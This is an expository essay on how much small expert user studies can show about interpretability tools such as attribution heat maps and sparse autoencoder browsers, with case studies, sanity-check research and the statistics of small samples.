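# Small expert user studies as evidence that interpretability tools work

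## Interpretability tools and the expert studies that test them

An interpretability tool is software that shows or describes how an artificial intelligence (AI) model arrives at its outputs. Engineers use these tools to trace a model's mistakes, and specialists in fields such as medicine or meteorology use them to judge whether to rely on a prediction. The tools are needed because few modern models consist of readable rules. A neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and even a model built from simple parts may have too many of them to follow by eye.

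To show that a tool works, many builders run an expert study, in which a few specialists, typically two to twelve, use the tool and report on it. The specialists may answer prepared questions, comment aloud as they work, fill in rating scales or sit for an interview. Such studies take few resources and reveal details that a score would not. They are also easy to overinterpret, because a session can support the claim that experts found the tool useful without supporting the claim that it gives a correct account of the model.

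### What the tools display

Feature attribution is the kind of tool that practitioners use most. It takes a single prediction and gives each input, such as a loan applicant's age, a score for how much it contributed. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, set out the basic recipe. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let x∖S be the same input after someone has removed or altered the part S. The importance of S is then

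f(x) − f(x∖S).

If a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.70, but at 0.55 when the loan size is blanked out, loan size gets a score of 0.15.

Two well-known methods build on this idea. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses that linear model's weights as the scores. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to the others, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.

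A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks inside a neural network. It is a second network that splits the first one's internal activity into many features, each intended to stand for one concept. "Feature" here means something found inside the model, whereas in attribution it means an input. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a small example using a model that sorts news articles into four topics. At one layer, the model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as 768 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE to rebuild those numbers from a wider layer of 6,144 units, one for each feature, of which only 8 may be active for any one token. Their browser, SAEfarer, shows the snippets of text that activate each feature most strongly and how the model classified the articles they came from. One feature responds to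 sports statistics and another to talk of hostages. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) puts the number of features in large language models at hundreds of thousands to millions, so a browser has to help its users decide where to look.

Interactive visual systems put several such displays on one screen and let the user filter and compare them. XALIGN, which Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues presented in October 2026, is built for random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. It shows two variants of SHAP (TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP) and LIME side by side as heat maps. Each row is an input, each column is a range of values, and the color shows whether that range pushes the prediction towards a class or away from it. Squares on top of the colors are sized by how many of the forest's if-then rules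 involve that range. A large square need not mean a large effect, because a rule deep in a tree may affect very few cases.

### Why the display is hard to check

Faithfulness is how closely a tool's output matches what the model does. Measuring it directly requires ground truth, which is the correct answer about the model, known independently of the tool and its users. For most models, nobody has this ground truth.

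Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the phrase. It can refer to facts about the world, such as which factors really make a borrower default, or to facts about the model, such as which factors move its prediction, sensible or not. An interpretability tool should be judged by the second. If a credit model relies on an irrelevant quirk of its data, a faithful tool has to show the quirk. This matters for expert studies because an expert's knowledge is mostly about the world. A meteorologist who sees a plausible pattern in a heat map can confirm that it fits the physics of clouds, but years of work with weather data do not help much in determining whether the forest uses that pattern.

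Measuring an input's importance by removing it is difficult with natural data. A loan application has no blank version of "age", so the researcher must fill in a substitute, and the result may be an applicant unlike any in the model's training data. The change in output then reflects how unusual the case is as well as how important age is. Methods that handle this differently give different results. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues ran three attribution methods on a forest that labels German loan applicants as good or bad risks. TreeSHAP and LIME both scored several middle-to-higher age ranges as lowering the risk, while KernelSHAP scored them close to zero. For the input "other installment plans", all three methods agreed, but the rules extracted from the same forest indicated the opposite effect.

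Users name an SAE feature by reading the snippets that activate it most, but the name may not fit snippets that activate it more weakly. Kerrigan and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations all concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. They also warn that their rankings measure only correlation. A feature may activate whenever the model predicts "Sports" without helping to produce that prediction.

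The difficulty grows with language models because an open-ended task such as summarizing may have several valid explanations, as the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) points out. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of interpretability methods. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge for 44.1% of them, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Yet 76.5% said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. The respondents may have been more satisfied than other users, as the paper acknowledges, but the results suggest that people can find a tool helpful without any means of knowing whether it is right.

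One way around the problem is to create test cases with a known answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generate artificial images, tables and time series from which they can remove a part cleanly. *Pando* (2026) uses models whose behavior follows a known decision tree. Researchers can also train a planted behavior, which is a flaw, trigger or tendency, into a model. They may then hold an auditing game, in which people or software agents who do not know the planted behavior try to discover it. They may also include a clean model without the behavior to count false alarms. Most expert studies use existing models and have no known answer to check against.

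### Three experts and a weather model

The evaluation of XALIGN is typical of these studies. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues recruited three specialists. Two were visualization experts, one with in-depth knowledge of both attribution and rule-based models and one who works regularly with attribution displays. The third was an expert in meteorological data who regularly uses output from ICON, a weather prediction model. The paper justifies the small panel by the tool's specialized nature and by established practice.

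Each expert took part in one think-aloud session, in which they said what they were thinking while they used the tool. The session began with a walkthrough on the German loan data. The main task was to use XALIGN to understand a random forest of 100 trees, which classified events using 32 attributes such as temperature, pressure and cloud cover. The researchers had identified 2,148 events by comparing ICON's figures for ice in the atmosphere with observations. The events fell into three classes: ice in both, ice in the weather model only, and ice in the observations only.

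The formal part had four phases:

1. Structured interpretation tasks on the "model only" class, to confirm that the expert could read the display.
2. Open-ended questions, to see whether the expert could gain insights with it. An insight, in this literature, is a conclusion about the model that a user draws with the tool, and it may be true or false.
3. Ratings on a five-point scale of agreement.
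4. A debrief about possible uses and improvements.

All three experts strongly agreed that they would use the visualization for other datasets. All three agreed that they could identify which features were driving the prediction, and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one expert agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

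That last result deserves more weight than the enthusiasm around it, since helping people understand why a model makes a prediction is close to the purpose of interpretability tools. The interviews support it. All three participants said the tool shows which features matter but makes it harder to see why a particular prediction came about, which the researchers attribute to interactions between features. The meteorological expert, who knew least about explanation methods, also had more trouble connecting the rules with the attribution scores. A satisfaction score alone would not have revealed these difficulties.

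The favorable answers are weaker evidence than they look. When an expert says she would use a tool on other data, she is predicting her own behavior after one session. An expert who agrees that he could identify the driving features is judging his own performance, and the published results do not show whether the features he picked out were the ones that drive the forest. The abstract lists "avoiding over-trust" among the uses participants found for XALIGN, but they only agreed that it would help with this. Nobody measured how much they trusted a prediction with and without the tool.

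The paper acknowledges much of this. It calls the study formative, meaning that it was run to improve the tool's design rather than to establish that the tool works. It lists as limitations that there were few participants, that the tool was not compared with any other tool or condition, and that only one participant knew the domain. It adds that single sessions give no evidence about long-term use. The study did prompt a design change. The experts wanted to compare the three classes side by side, so the researchers later added a tab for this, which they say they have not evaluated.

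### Two experts and a forest of trees

Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with two domain experts in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*. Their system groups similar trees in a random forest into clusters, so users don't have to read every tree or rely on a single summary of them all. Neither expert had helped build the system. Both worked regularly with machine learning, and one worked with random forests. They practiced on a simple dataset about penguins, then moved to one about types of glass, with nine features and six classes, and worked through six questions while thinking aloud.

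The first three questions were about the most important features, the model's performance, and the class it misclassifies most. Both experts handled these well. The next two were about how the model identifies headlamp glass and why it misclassifies building glass. The experts found several factors but were unsure whether they had enough information. The sixth question was about the tool's faithfulness, or how well the clusters represent the forest, and the less experienced expert did not know how to judge this.

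Afterwards they filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. They gave the system 70 and 82.5, compared with a usual average of 68. In both studies, users liked the display and could read facts off it, but they lost confidence when they had to say how the model reaches a decision. This similarity is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the studies had only five participants in total and share an author, Tatiana von Landesberger.

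Kerrigan and colleagues ran the same kind of trial on SAEfarer, the SAE browser. Five PhD students each had half an hour to explore the news classifier, then completed a usability questionnaire and an interview. The average score was 79, or "Good" on the questionnaire's adjective scale. But some students doubted the features themselves, partly because they could not reproduce a feature's behavior with their own test sentences. One called SAEfarer "a nice tool, for sure" but said the quality of the SAEs would limit it. The usability score does not reflect that complaint because the questionnaire covers the software, not the features it displays.

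### How common the design is

Several surveys have measured how often people take part in testing such tools. Their figures range from under 1% to about three quarters, mostly because they counted different things.

The lowest figure is 0.7%, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained terms that suggested human evaluation. Of these, 128 reported some form of human study, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254.

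That share is surely too low as an estimate of how many papers include a human study. The search could find a study only if the title or abstract put a word such as "human" or "user" next to a word such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The second list left out "study" and the first left out "expert", so the search would have missed XALIGN, whose abstract mentions an "expert evaluation with three specialists". Suh and colleagues allow for such errors and point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11%. Far more of the papers, 56%, claimed to test faithfulness. Their count left out human–computer interaction venues, where user studies are more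 common.

Of the 128 papers that did involve people, thirteen did not report how many participants they had, and some had only two or three domain experts. Many in effect asked participants whether the explanation was explainable, yes or no.

Visualization research, the field that systems like XALIGN come from, usually involves human participants. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) found them in 74.1% of the papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of IEEE VIS, the field's main conference. Zhang (2025), in *Complex Cognition*, reviewed 230 papers on visual analytics systems from three conferences between 2007 and 2021. About 48% used case studies, which narrate how someone worked through a problem with the system, and about 32% used interviews. Fewer than 7% ran an experiment comparing how well people perform with different tools. As Zhang points out, a case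 study cannot show that the tool caused the result. But experiments are hard to run on these systems because the tasks are open-ended. One analyst may compare models one by one while another goes feature by feature, and requiring both to follow the same procedure may leave one of them unable to finish.

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, looked more narrowly at 52 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning, all chosen because they included some evaluation. All of them used case-study-style validation, sometimes with an imagined user. Of the 52, 65.4% also reported users' opinions, and eight (15.4%) measured how well users performed.

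*State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 papers on visualization systems that use language models. Twenty-five had a user evaluation, with a median of 12 participants. Earlier surveys found medians of 9 in visualization generally and 13 in software visualization. Those medians cover students and novices as well as experts. Panels of two or three are small even for the field, though not unheard of. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found between 2 and 21 users in qualitative studies. In nearly all the user evaluations that Brossier and colleagues read, researchers watched people use the system, interviewed them, and gave them a questionnaire, much as in the XALIGN sessions.

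### What the experts' approval is evidence for

If XALIGN's heat maps had misrepresented the forest over some range of temperatures, the three experts would probably have given much the same ratings, because they had no independent knowledge of the forest. Nobody measured uplift, the improvement in success with a tool over the same task done without it, so the ratings might also have been the same if a plain bar chart would have worked as well. The experts might also have rated the tool somewhat more favorably than they felt. Participants who know they are talking to a tool's makers pick up demand characteristics, which are cues about the answer the researchers hope for.

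XALIGN's heat maps may be accurate and helpful to its users, but the experts' ratings would look similar even if they were not. The ratings are evidence that a handful of experts could use the display and liked it, but it is unclear what else they are evidence for.

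## Stating what the study has to show

A favorable expert study can lead readers to believe six different claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that experts can operate the tool, that they like it, that they read its display correctly, that their conclusions about the model are true, that the tool caused them to reach those conclusions, and that the result holds for other users and models.

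### Six claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can operate the tool | They complete set tasks without help | They get stuck, or the researcher has to step in |
| Experts like it | They rate it highly and keep using it after the study | They rate it poorly, or praise it and never open it again |
| Experts read the display correctly | They answer questions whose answers are on the screen | They misread it, for example by taking a count of rules for the size of an effect |
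| Their conclusions about the model are true | The conclusions match a known answer or predict what the model does with new inputs | The predictions fail, or experts draw the same conclusions from a display of a scrambled model |
| The tool caused the conclusions | People succeed more often with the tool than without it | People do as well with a simpler tool, or believed the same thing beforehand |
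| The result holds more widely | New users, new models and a fresh run of the tool give similar results | The success disappears when one of these changes |

It is fairly easy to test whether people can read a display correctly. Kerrigan and colleagues had their five students answer questions about a practice model first, partly to check that they could interpret SAEfarer's charts. The students then explored the news classifier freely for half an hour, and nobody marked their conclusions. Some found features associated with many errors, in articles where the model's mistakes seemed reasonable. They could not tell whether the model's prediction or the dataset's label was wrong, because SAEfarer showed only a few words around each token.

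Whether a tool caused people's conclusions depends on what they would have concluded without it. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested the web application ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates. ELIA shows three analyses of a language model's inner workings, and a second AI model explains each one in plain language. The students answered three multiple-choice questions on each analysis. Novices averaged 95% and the most experienced students 100%. Experience had no statistically significant correlation with the scores (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), so Eidt and Feldhus concluded that the explanations "helped bridge the knowledge gap".

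That conclusion is causal, but the study had no comparison group that worked without the explanations. Easy questions would have produced the same pattern. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant. Novices also scored 95%, which left experienced students little room to do better. The scores suggest that students could follow ELIA's pages, but the study can't show how much the explanations helped.

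A study's result may not carry over even to a second training run of the same tool. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both runs. An expert whose conclusion rests on a single feature might not find it again if the researchers retrained the SAE. Results may also not carry over between kinds of tool. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. According to *PatchLens* (2026), almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from methods outside this field.

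### From "useful" to "insight"

The usual argument for a tool starts from what experts said about it and ends with the conclusion that it gives people real insight, meaning true beliefs about the model that they owe to the tool. Written out, it needs seven premises:

1. Experts said that the tool was useful.
2. They meant it, and were not just being polite to its makers.
3. They found it useful because they learned something about the model, and not because the screen was tidy or confirmed what they already believed.
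4. They read the display correctly.
5. The display matches what the model does.
6. They would not have learned the same thing without the tool.
7. Other people, working with other models, would learn as much.

A satisfaction interview shows what the experts said about the tool. An interviewer who asks for examples can also get some evidence of whether they meant it and what they think they learned, and may catch a misreading. But even a well-conducted interview doesn't test the last three premises.

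Experts often have an opinion on whether the display matches the model, but that opinion reflects how convincing they find the display. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that human judgment measures only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need one. This is right about opinions, but experts can still help test faithfulness. They can use the display to predict what the model will do with a new input, then run the model and check the prediction against its output.

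People's sense of having understood a model is not a good substitute either. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally increased participants' sense that they understood a model, but had mixed effects on measured understanding, such as how well participants could predict the model's output. The comparison is rough because, by the survey's classification, only nine of the papers measured both.

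A measured improvement in people's work would be much stronger evidence that the tool helps, but it would not show that the display is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when they should, and their decisions improve. Yet every heat map is false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's output. This tool would be good for someone who only wants to know when to rely on the model, but dangerous for a judge who wants to know why a model rated a defendant as likely to reoffend.

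A study that reports "faithfulness" should also specify what the explanations are faithful to. Eidt and Feldhus report faithfulness of 87% to 100% for ELIA's explanations, but they measured whether the AI-written text agreed with the analysis on the screen. The text could agree perfectly with a heat map that was wrong about the model. For one of the three analyses, which traces paths through the network, they also disabled the parts it had picked out. This changed the model's output much more than disabling random parts did, which is evidence about the model itself.

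Without ground truth, researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation marks as important. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore asks researchers to justify the measure they choose. It uses the example of the notices lenders send to explain why they refused credit. An applicant's income might seem decisive when compared with the incomes of approved applicants but unimportant when compared with the average applicant's. Someone has to decide which comparison the notice should reflect before testing whether it is faithful.

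### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed that a paper's claim should match its type of evaluation. They described three levels of evaluation, which researchers still use.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task, or a shortened version of it, such as doctors making diagnoses. Researchers judge the explanation by the result, for example whether users find more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much explanations from other people help with the same task.

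Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, often laypeople, but gives them a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or name a change to the input that would change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It scores explanations on a formal property, such as how few inputs they use, and is most appropriate when earlier studies with people have shown that the property matters.

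Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe their evaluation of XALIGN as "closest to the application-grounded category" because domain experts interpreted explanations on a real dataset. This description fits the data and one of the three participants, the meteorological expert. But whether a study is application-grounded also depends on what the experts do and how the researchers judge the result. A meteorologist's real task might be to find the conditions in which ICON predicts ice that isn't there. An application-grounded study would count how many of these conditions experts identified correctly, and compare that with their results using another source of explanation. The XALIGN sessions did not include this count or comparison.

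The ratings don't fit the human-grounded level well either. In that level's preference tests, people choose between two explanations, but the XALIGN experts saw only one system.

Who counts as an expert also depends on the task. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested a system for exploring SAE features with 12 computer science students. All had taken part in research on language models, but only three had experience in explainability research. These students may resemble the system's real users more than a senior specialist from another field would.

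### Convincing maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* how unfaithful an appealing display can be. They studied saliency maps, the form that feature attribution takes for images. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. They did this in steps, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal.

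Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. The unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model or training data. For a picture of a bird, such a map outlines the bird, so a viewer who expects the network to respond to the bird will find it convincing.

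Some failures could not be seen by eye. With a method called Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible through several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, became unrelated to the originals almost at once. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could memorize but which left them only guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the handwritten digit. Nobody showed the maps to experts, but experts who approved of such a map for the trained network would have had little reason to reject it for the scrambled one.

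Later work has weakened the case against particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the original images mostly showed a single object. Even an untrained network may respond to the only object in an image, so a similar map before and after scrambling could be correct. They built tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image, such as one of two objects side by side. Guided Backprop's maps did change on these tasks, and they highlighted the right object.

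Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with using the test to rank methods. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because each new one differs from the last. Scrambling only the upper layers leaves much of the network's processing in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Guided Backprop, which does badly on the test, outperformed several gradient methods when the researchers blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

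Neither paper rejects the basic principle that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, and researchers have since applied it to newer tools. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with scrambled weights. They then used a common automated score, which measures how well a language model can recognize where a feature activates from a short description of it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and scrambled models, even though the features differed. Features from scrambled models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from the later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens.

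In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model intact and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of these features, and the fourth, the type that SAEfarer uses, recovered 43%.

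*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found statistically significant "responses" to human emotions. The paper collects similar results for several kinds of interpretability method and recommends comparing every finding with what the same method produces on a randomized network, which it calls a low bar. An expert study could do the equivalent by including some displays from a randomized network without telling the experts which ones. If the experts were just as satisfied with those, their satisfaction would not be evidence that the tool's displays were faithful.

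### What formative studies claim

Tool builders can reply that they never set out to meet this standard. Many expert studies are formative, meant to find out what to fix. A few experts talking freely may be more useful for that than a controlled experiment, and one expert misreading a chart is enough to show that the chart can mislead. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own rule is that evidence should match the claim, so a modest claim needs only modest evidence.

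I accept that reply when a paper's wording is modest throughout. Kerrigan and colleagues, for example, set out to assess SAEfarer's usability and how to improve it. In their abstract, they call the evaluation a pilot and claim no result from it, and their main finding in the text is that participants "liked SAEfarer, but pointed out several ways to improve it".

The wording of the claims about XALIGN is less consistent. According to the results section, participants found the tool useful for identifying features that "may be driving model predictions". The abstract uses "influential features" instead, and the conclusion uses "important features", although nobody checked whether the features were influential or important. The changes are small, and the limitations section is candid, but someone who reads only the abstract would come away with a stronger claim than the sessions support.

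Eidt and Feldhus go further, writing in their abstract that a user study "empirically validated" the effectiveness of their approach. The same sentence gives the finding that users preferred interactive displays to static ones. Their limitations section describes the study as "limited to subjective ratings and short-term interactions". They don't call it formative, so they can't use that defense. Their results would support the plainer claim that 18 students preferred the interactive displays and answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly.

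## Deciding how many participants are enough

How many participants a study needs depends on what the researchers want to claim. One confused expert can be enough to show that an interface has a fault. Showing that experts usually succeed with a tool takes many more people, and showing that they succeed because of the tool takes more still. The best-known figure, five participants, comes from research on finding faults and does not apply to claims about success.

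### Finding faults in an interface

Suppose each user has a probability p of running into a particular fault. One user then misses it with probability 1 − p. If the users don't influence each other, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When every fault is equally easy to find, this is also the share of all the faults that n users should find between them.

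Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, modeled the share of faults that n participants find as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that one participant finds a given fault. They fitted this formula to data on 11 interfaces. Users had carried out tasks on five of them, and evaluators had inspected the other six against established design principles. The average p was 0.31. With that average, five users would all miss a given fault with probability 0.69^5, or about 0.16, so they would find about 84% of the faults. Ten users would find about 98%.

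The result depends heavily on p. If p is 0.10, five users find only about 41% of the faults, and it takes about 18 users to find 85%. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest value came from a suite of office programs in which 15 users ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user.

Expertise also made a large difference, and it can matter as much as the number of people on a panel. Three groups inspected the same telephone banking system, and p was 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists in both usability and that kind of interface. By the formula, five people from each group would find about 69%, 91% and 99% of the faults, respectively.

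An average value of p can mislead, because some faults affect almost everyone and others almost no one. If half the faults affect 57% of users and the other half affect 5%, the average is still 31%. Five users would then find nearly all the common faults but only 23% of the rare ones, or 61% overall, instead of the 84% that the formula predicts from the average. Nielsen and Landauer knew that faults differ in this way, but the simple formula fitted their data well. In *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, Sauro interprets the result more narrowly: five users reveal about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, and only on the tasks that the researchers set.

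The formula also counts every fault equally. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, found that it held for simple counts of problems in their own data but could be highly misleading once they considered the problems' frequency and severity. In an interpretability tool, a badly placed menu would count the same as a symbol that experts misread as showing the size of an effect, although only the symbol would lead them to false conclusions about the model.

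### The argument over five users

*Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) popularized testing with five users. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003) checked how reliable this was by testing 60 users and drawing random sets from them. *The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015), a review for US government statisticians, reports that sets of five found 85% of the problems on average, almost exactly what the formula predicts, but individual sets found anywhere from 55% to 99%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%. Researchers who test only one set of five can't tell whether they drew a good set or a bad one.

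Spool and Schroeder reported a much larger shortfall in 2001, when the first five users of a shopping site found only 35% of its problems. *Eight is Not Enough*, by Perfetti, describes the test, in which 18 people who regularly bought music online received money to buy CDs of their choice. They found 247 problems, and each new person found more than five that nobody had found before. The team estimated that the site had over 600 in total. The 35% must refer to the 247 problems found, since 35% of 600 would be 210, leaving fewer than three new problems for each of the other 13 people. The first five users therefore found about 14% of the estimated total.

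Perfetti's explanation is that no two shoppers wanted the same product or used the site the same way, whereas people testing ordinary software had a limited set of things to do. Experts who explore a model freely are more like the shoppers. In the SAEfarer trial, for example, five students each had half an hour to explore 6,144 features as they chose, so a fault that one student found may have been in a part of the tool that the others never opened.

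Nielsen's five-user rule applies to each round of design, not to the whole project. He advised teams that can afford 15 users to test them in three rounds of five, fixing the faults they find between rounds. The later rounds catch most of the faults that the first one missed and check whether the repairs worked. Nielsen and Landauer's 1993 paper did not propose five for every project either. In its worked examples, the most economical number of test users was 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013), in *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, examined 50 works that cited the 1993 paper and found that 31 had simply adopted the five-user assumption, though many of these acknowledged its limits.

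This defense of Nielsen is fair, but it does not apply to a study that stops after one round. XALIGN's new comparison tab was not tested in a second round, so its designers don't know whether it solved the problem or introduced another. Nielsen also advised testing three or four people from each group when a product has two distinct groups of users. XALIGN's panel had two visualization experts and one meteorological expert.

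The number of evaluators also matters. Fox describes an experiment in which four evaluators watched the same recordings of usability sessions and listed 93 problems between them. Only 20% of the problems appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. The experimenters concluded that adding an evaluator may help about as much as adding a participant, which is useful when participants are scarce.

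### Why the formula cannot show that a tool works

One expert misreading a chart proves that it can mislead people, but the next expert may still misread a chart that the first read correctly. The formula covers only faults. In it, p is the chance that a user runs into a fault, and the result is the share of faults that users have run into so far. It doesn't measure how often people reach a correct conclusion or whether the display matches the model. Five users might find no fault with a well-designed browser even if it showed maps from a scrambled network.

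Macefield (2009), in *How To Specify the Participant Group Size for Usability Studies*, points out that research on group sizes deals almost exclusively with finding problems, although many studies have another purpose, such as choosing between two interfaces. Macefield suggests 5 to 10 participants as a starting point for finding problems and 10 to 12 for a statistical comparison. Fox also recommends 5 to 10 for finding problems, but 20 to 30 from each group of users for a comparison. The two disagree about comparisons because no single number can be right for all of them. Detecting a small difference takes more participants than detecting a large one.

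### What a perfect score can show

Suppose three experts use a tool to work out which input drives a model's predictions, and all three get it right. The success rate among all such experts could still be much lower than 100%. If it were only 50%, all three would succeed 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is too often to rule out a rate of 50%.

A 95% confidence interval rules out any rate so low that a result this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time. (The other 2.5% is for rates that are too high, which cannot arise here because nobody failed.) The lower end L for three experts therefore satisfies

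L^3 = 0.025,

which gives L = 0.29. Three successes out of three are compatible with any success rate from 29% to 100%. For five out of five the equation is L^5 = 0.025, and the interval starts at 48%.

The same method gives the lower end of the interval for other panels, including those in which one expert fails.

| Number of experts | Lower end if all succeed | Lower end if all but one succeed |
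|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 1% |
| 3 | 29% | 9% |
| 5 | 48% | 28% |
| 12 | 74% | 62% |
| 20 | 83% | 75% |

Whether 48% is impressive depends on how often people would succeed by guessing. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model uses an applicant's age, a guesser is right half the time, and the interval for five correct answers out of five still includes that rate. If the expert has to pick one input out of 32, a guesser is right about 3% of the time, so even three correct answers out of five are good evidence that the experts weren't guessing. They may still have relied on their knowledge of the subject instead of the tool.

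These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the experts are a random sample of the people the claim is about, and a panel of colleagues and acquaintances is not. They also apply only to what the researchers counted. All three XALIGN experts strongly agreed that they would use the visualization on other datasets, so the interval from 29% to 100% is for the share of similar experts who would agree, not the share who would be right about the forest.

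### Comparing two small groups

To show that a tool makes a difference, researchers need a comparison group that works without it. Suppose they randomly split ten experts into two groups of five. All five with the tool succeed, and one of the five without it does. Fisher's exact test, the usual test for counts this small, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven.

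1. Assume that the tool makes no difference, so that the same six people would have succeeded in either group.
2. Count the ways in which those six successes could fall among the ten people. There are 210.
3. Count the ways that put five successes in the tool group and one in the other. There are 5, one for each person in the other group who might be the sixth success.
4. Add the 5 ways that are just as uneven in the opposite direction.

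The p-value is 10/210, or 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. (This p is a different quantity from the p in the fault-finding formula.) The result would not be significant if two people without the tool succeeded instead of one. There would then be seven successes and 120 ways to place them. Ten of these put five successes in the tool group and two in the other, and another ten do the reverse, so the p-value would be 20/120, or 0.17.

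If each expert contributes a single success or failure, a study with three people per group cannot produce a significant result at the usual 0.05 level. Even if everyone succeeds with the tool and nobody does without it, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Repeated trials per expert provide more information.

Small groups also miss real effects. If a tool doubles the success rate from 40% to 80%, a study comparing five participants who use it with five who don't would reach significance only about 14% of the time. That percentage is the study's power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. A non-significant result from such a study is almost no evidence that the tool is useless.

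Researchers can report the smallest difference their study could reliably detect. *PatchLens* does this for a browser tool of the same name, which lets people without AI training inspect and alter a language model's internal states. The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool, and then gave them 13 multiple-choice questions. They calculated that the study had 80% power to detect a difference of 2.20 questions between the groups.

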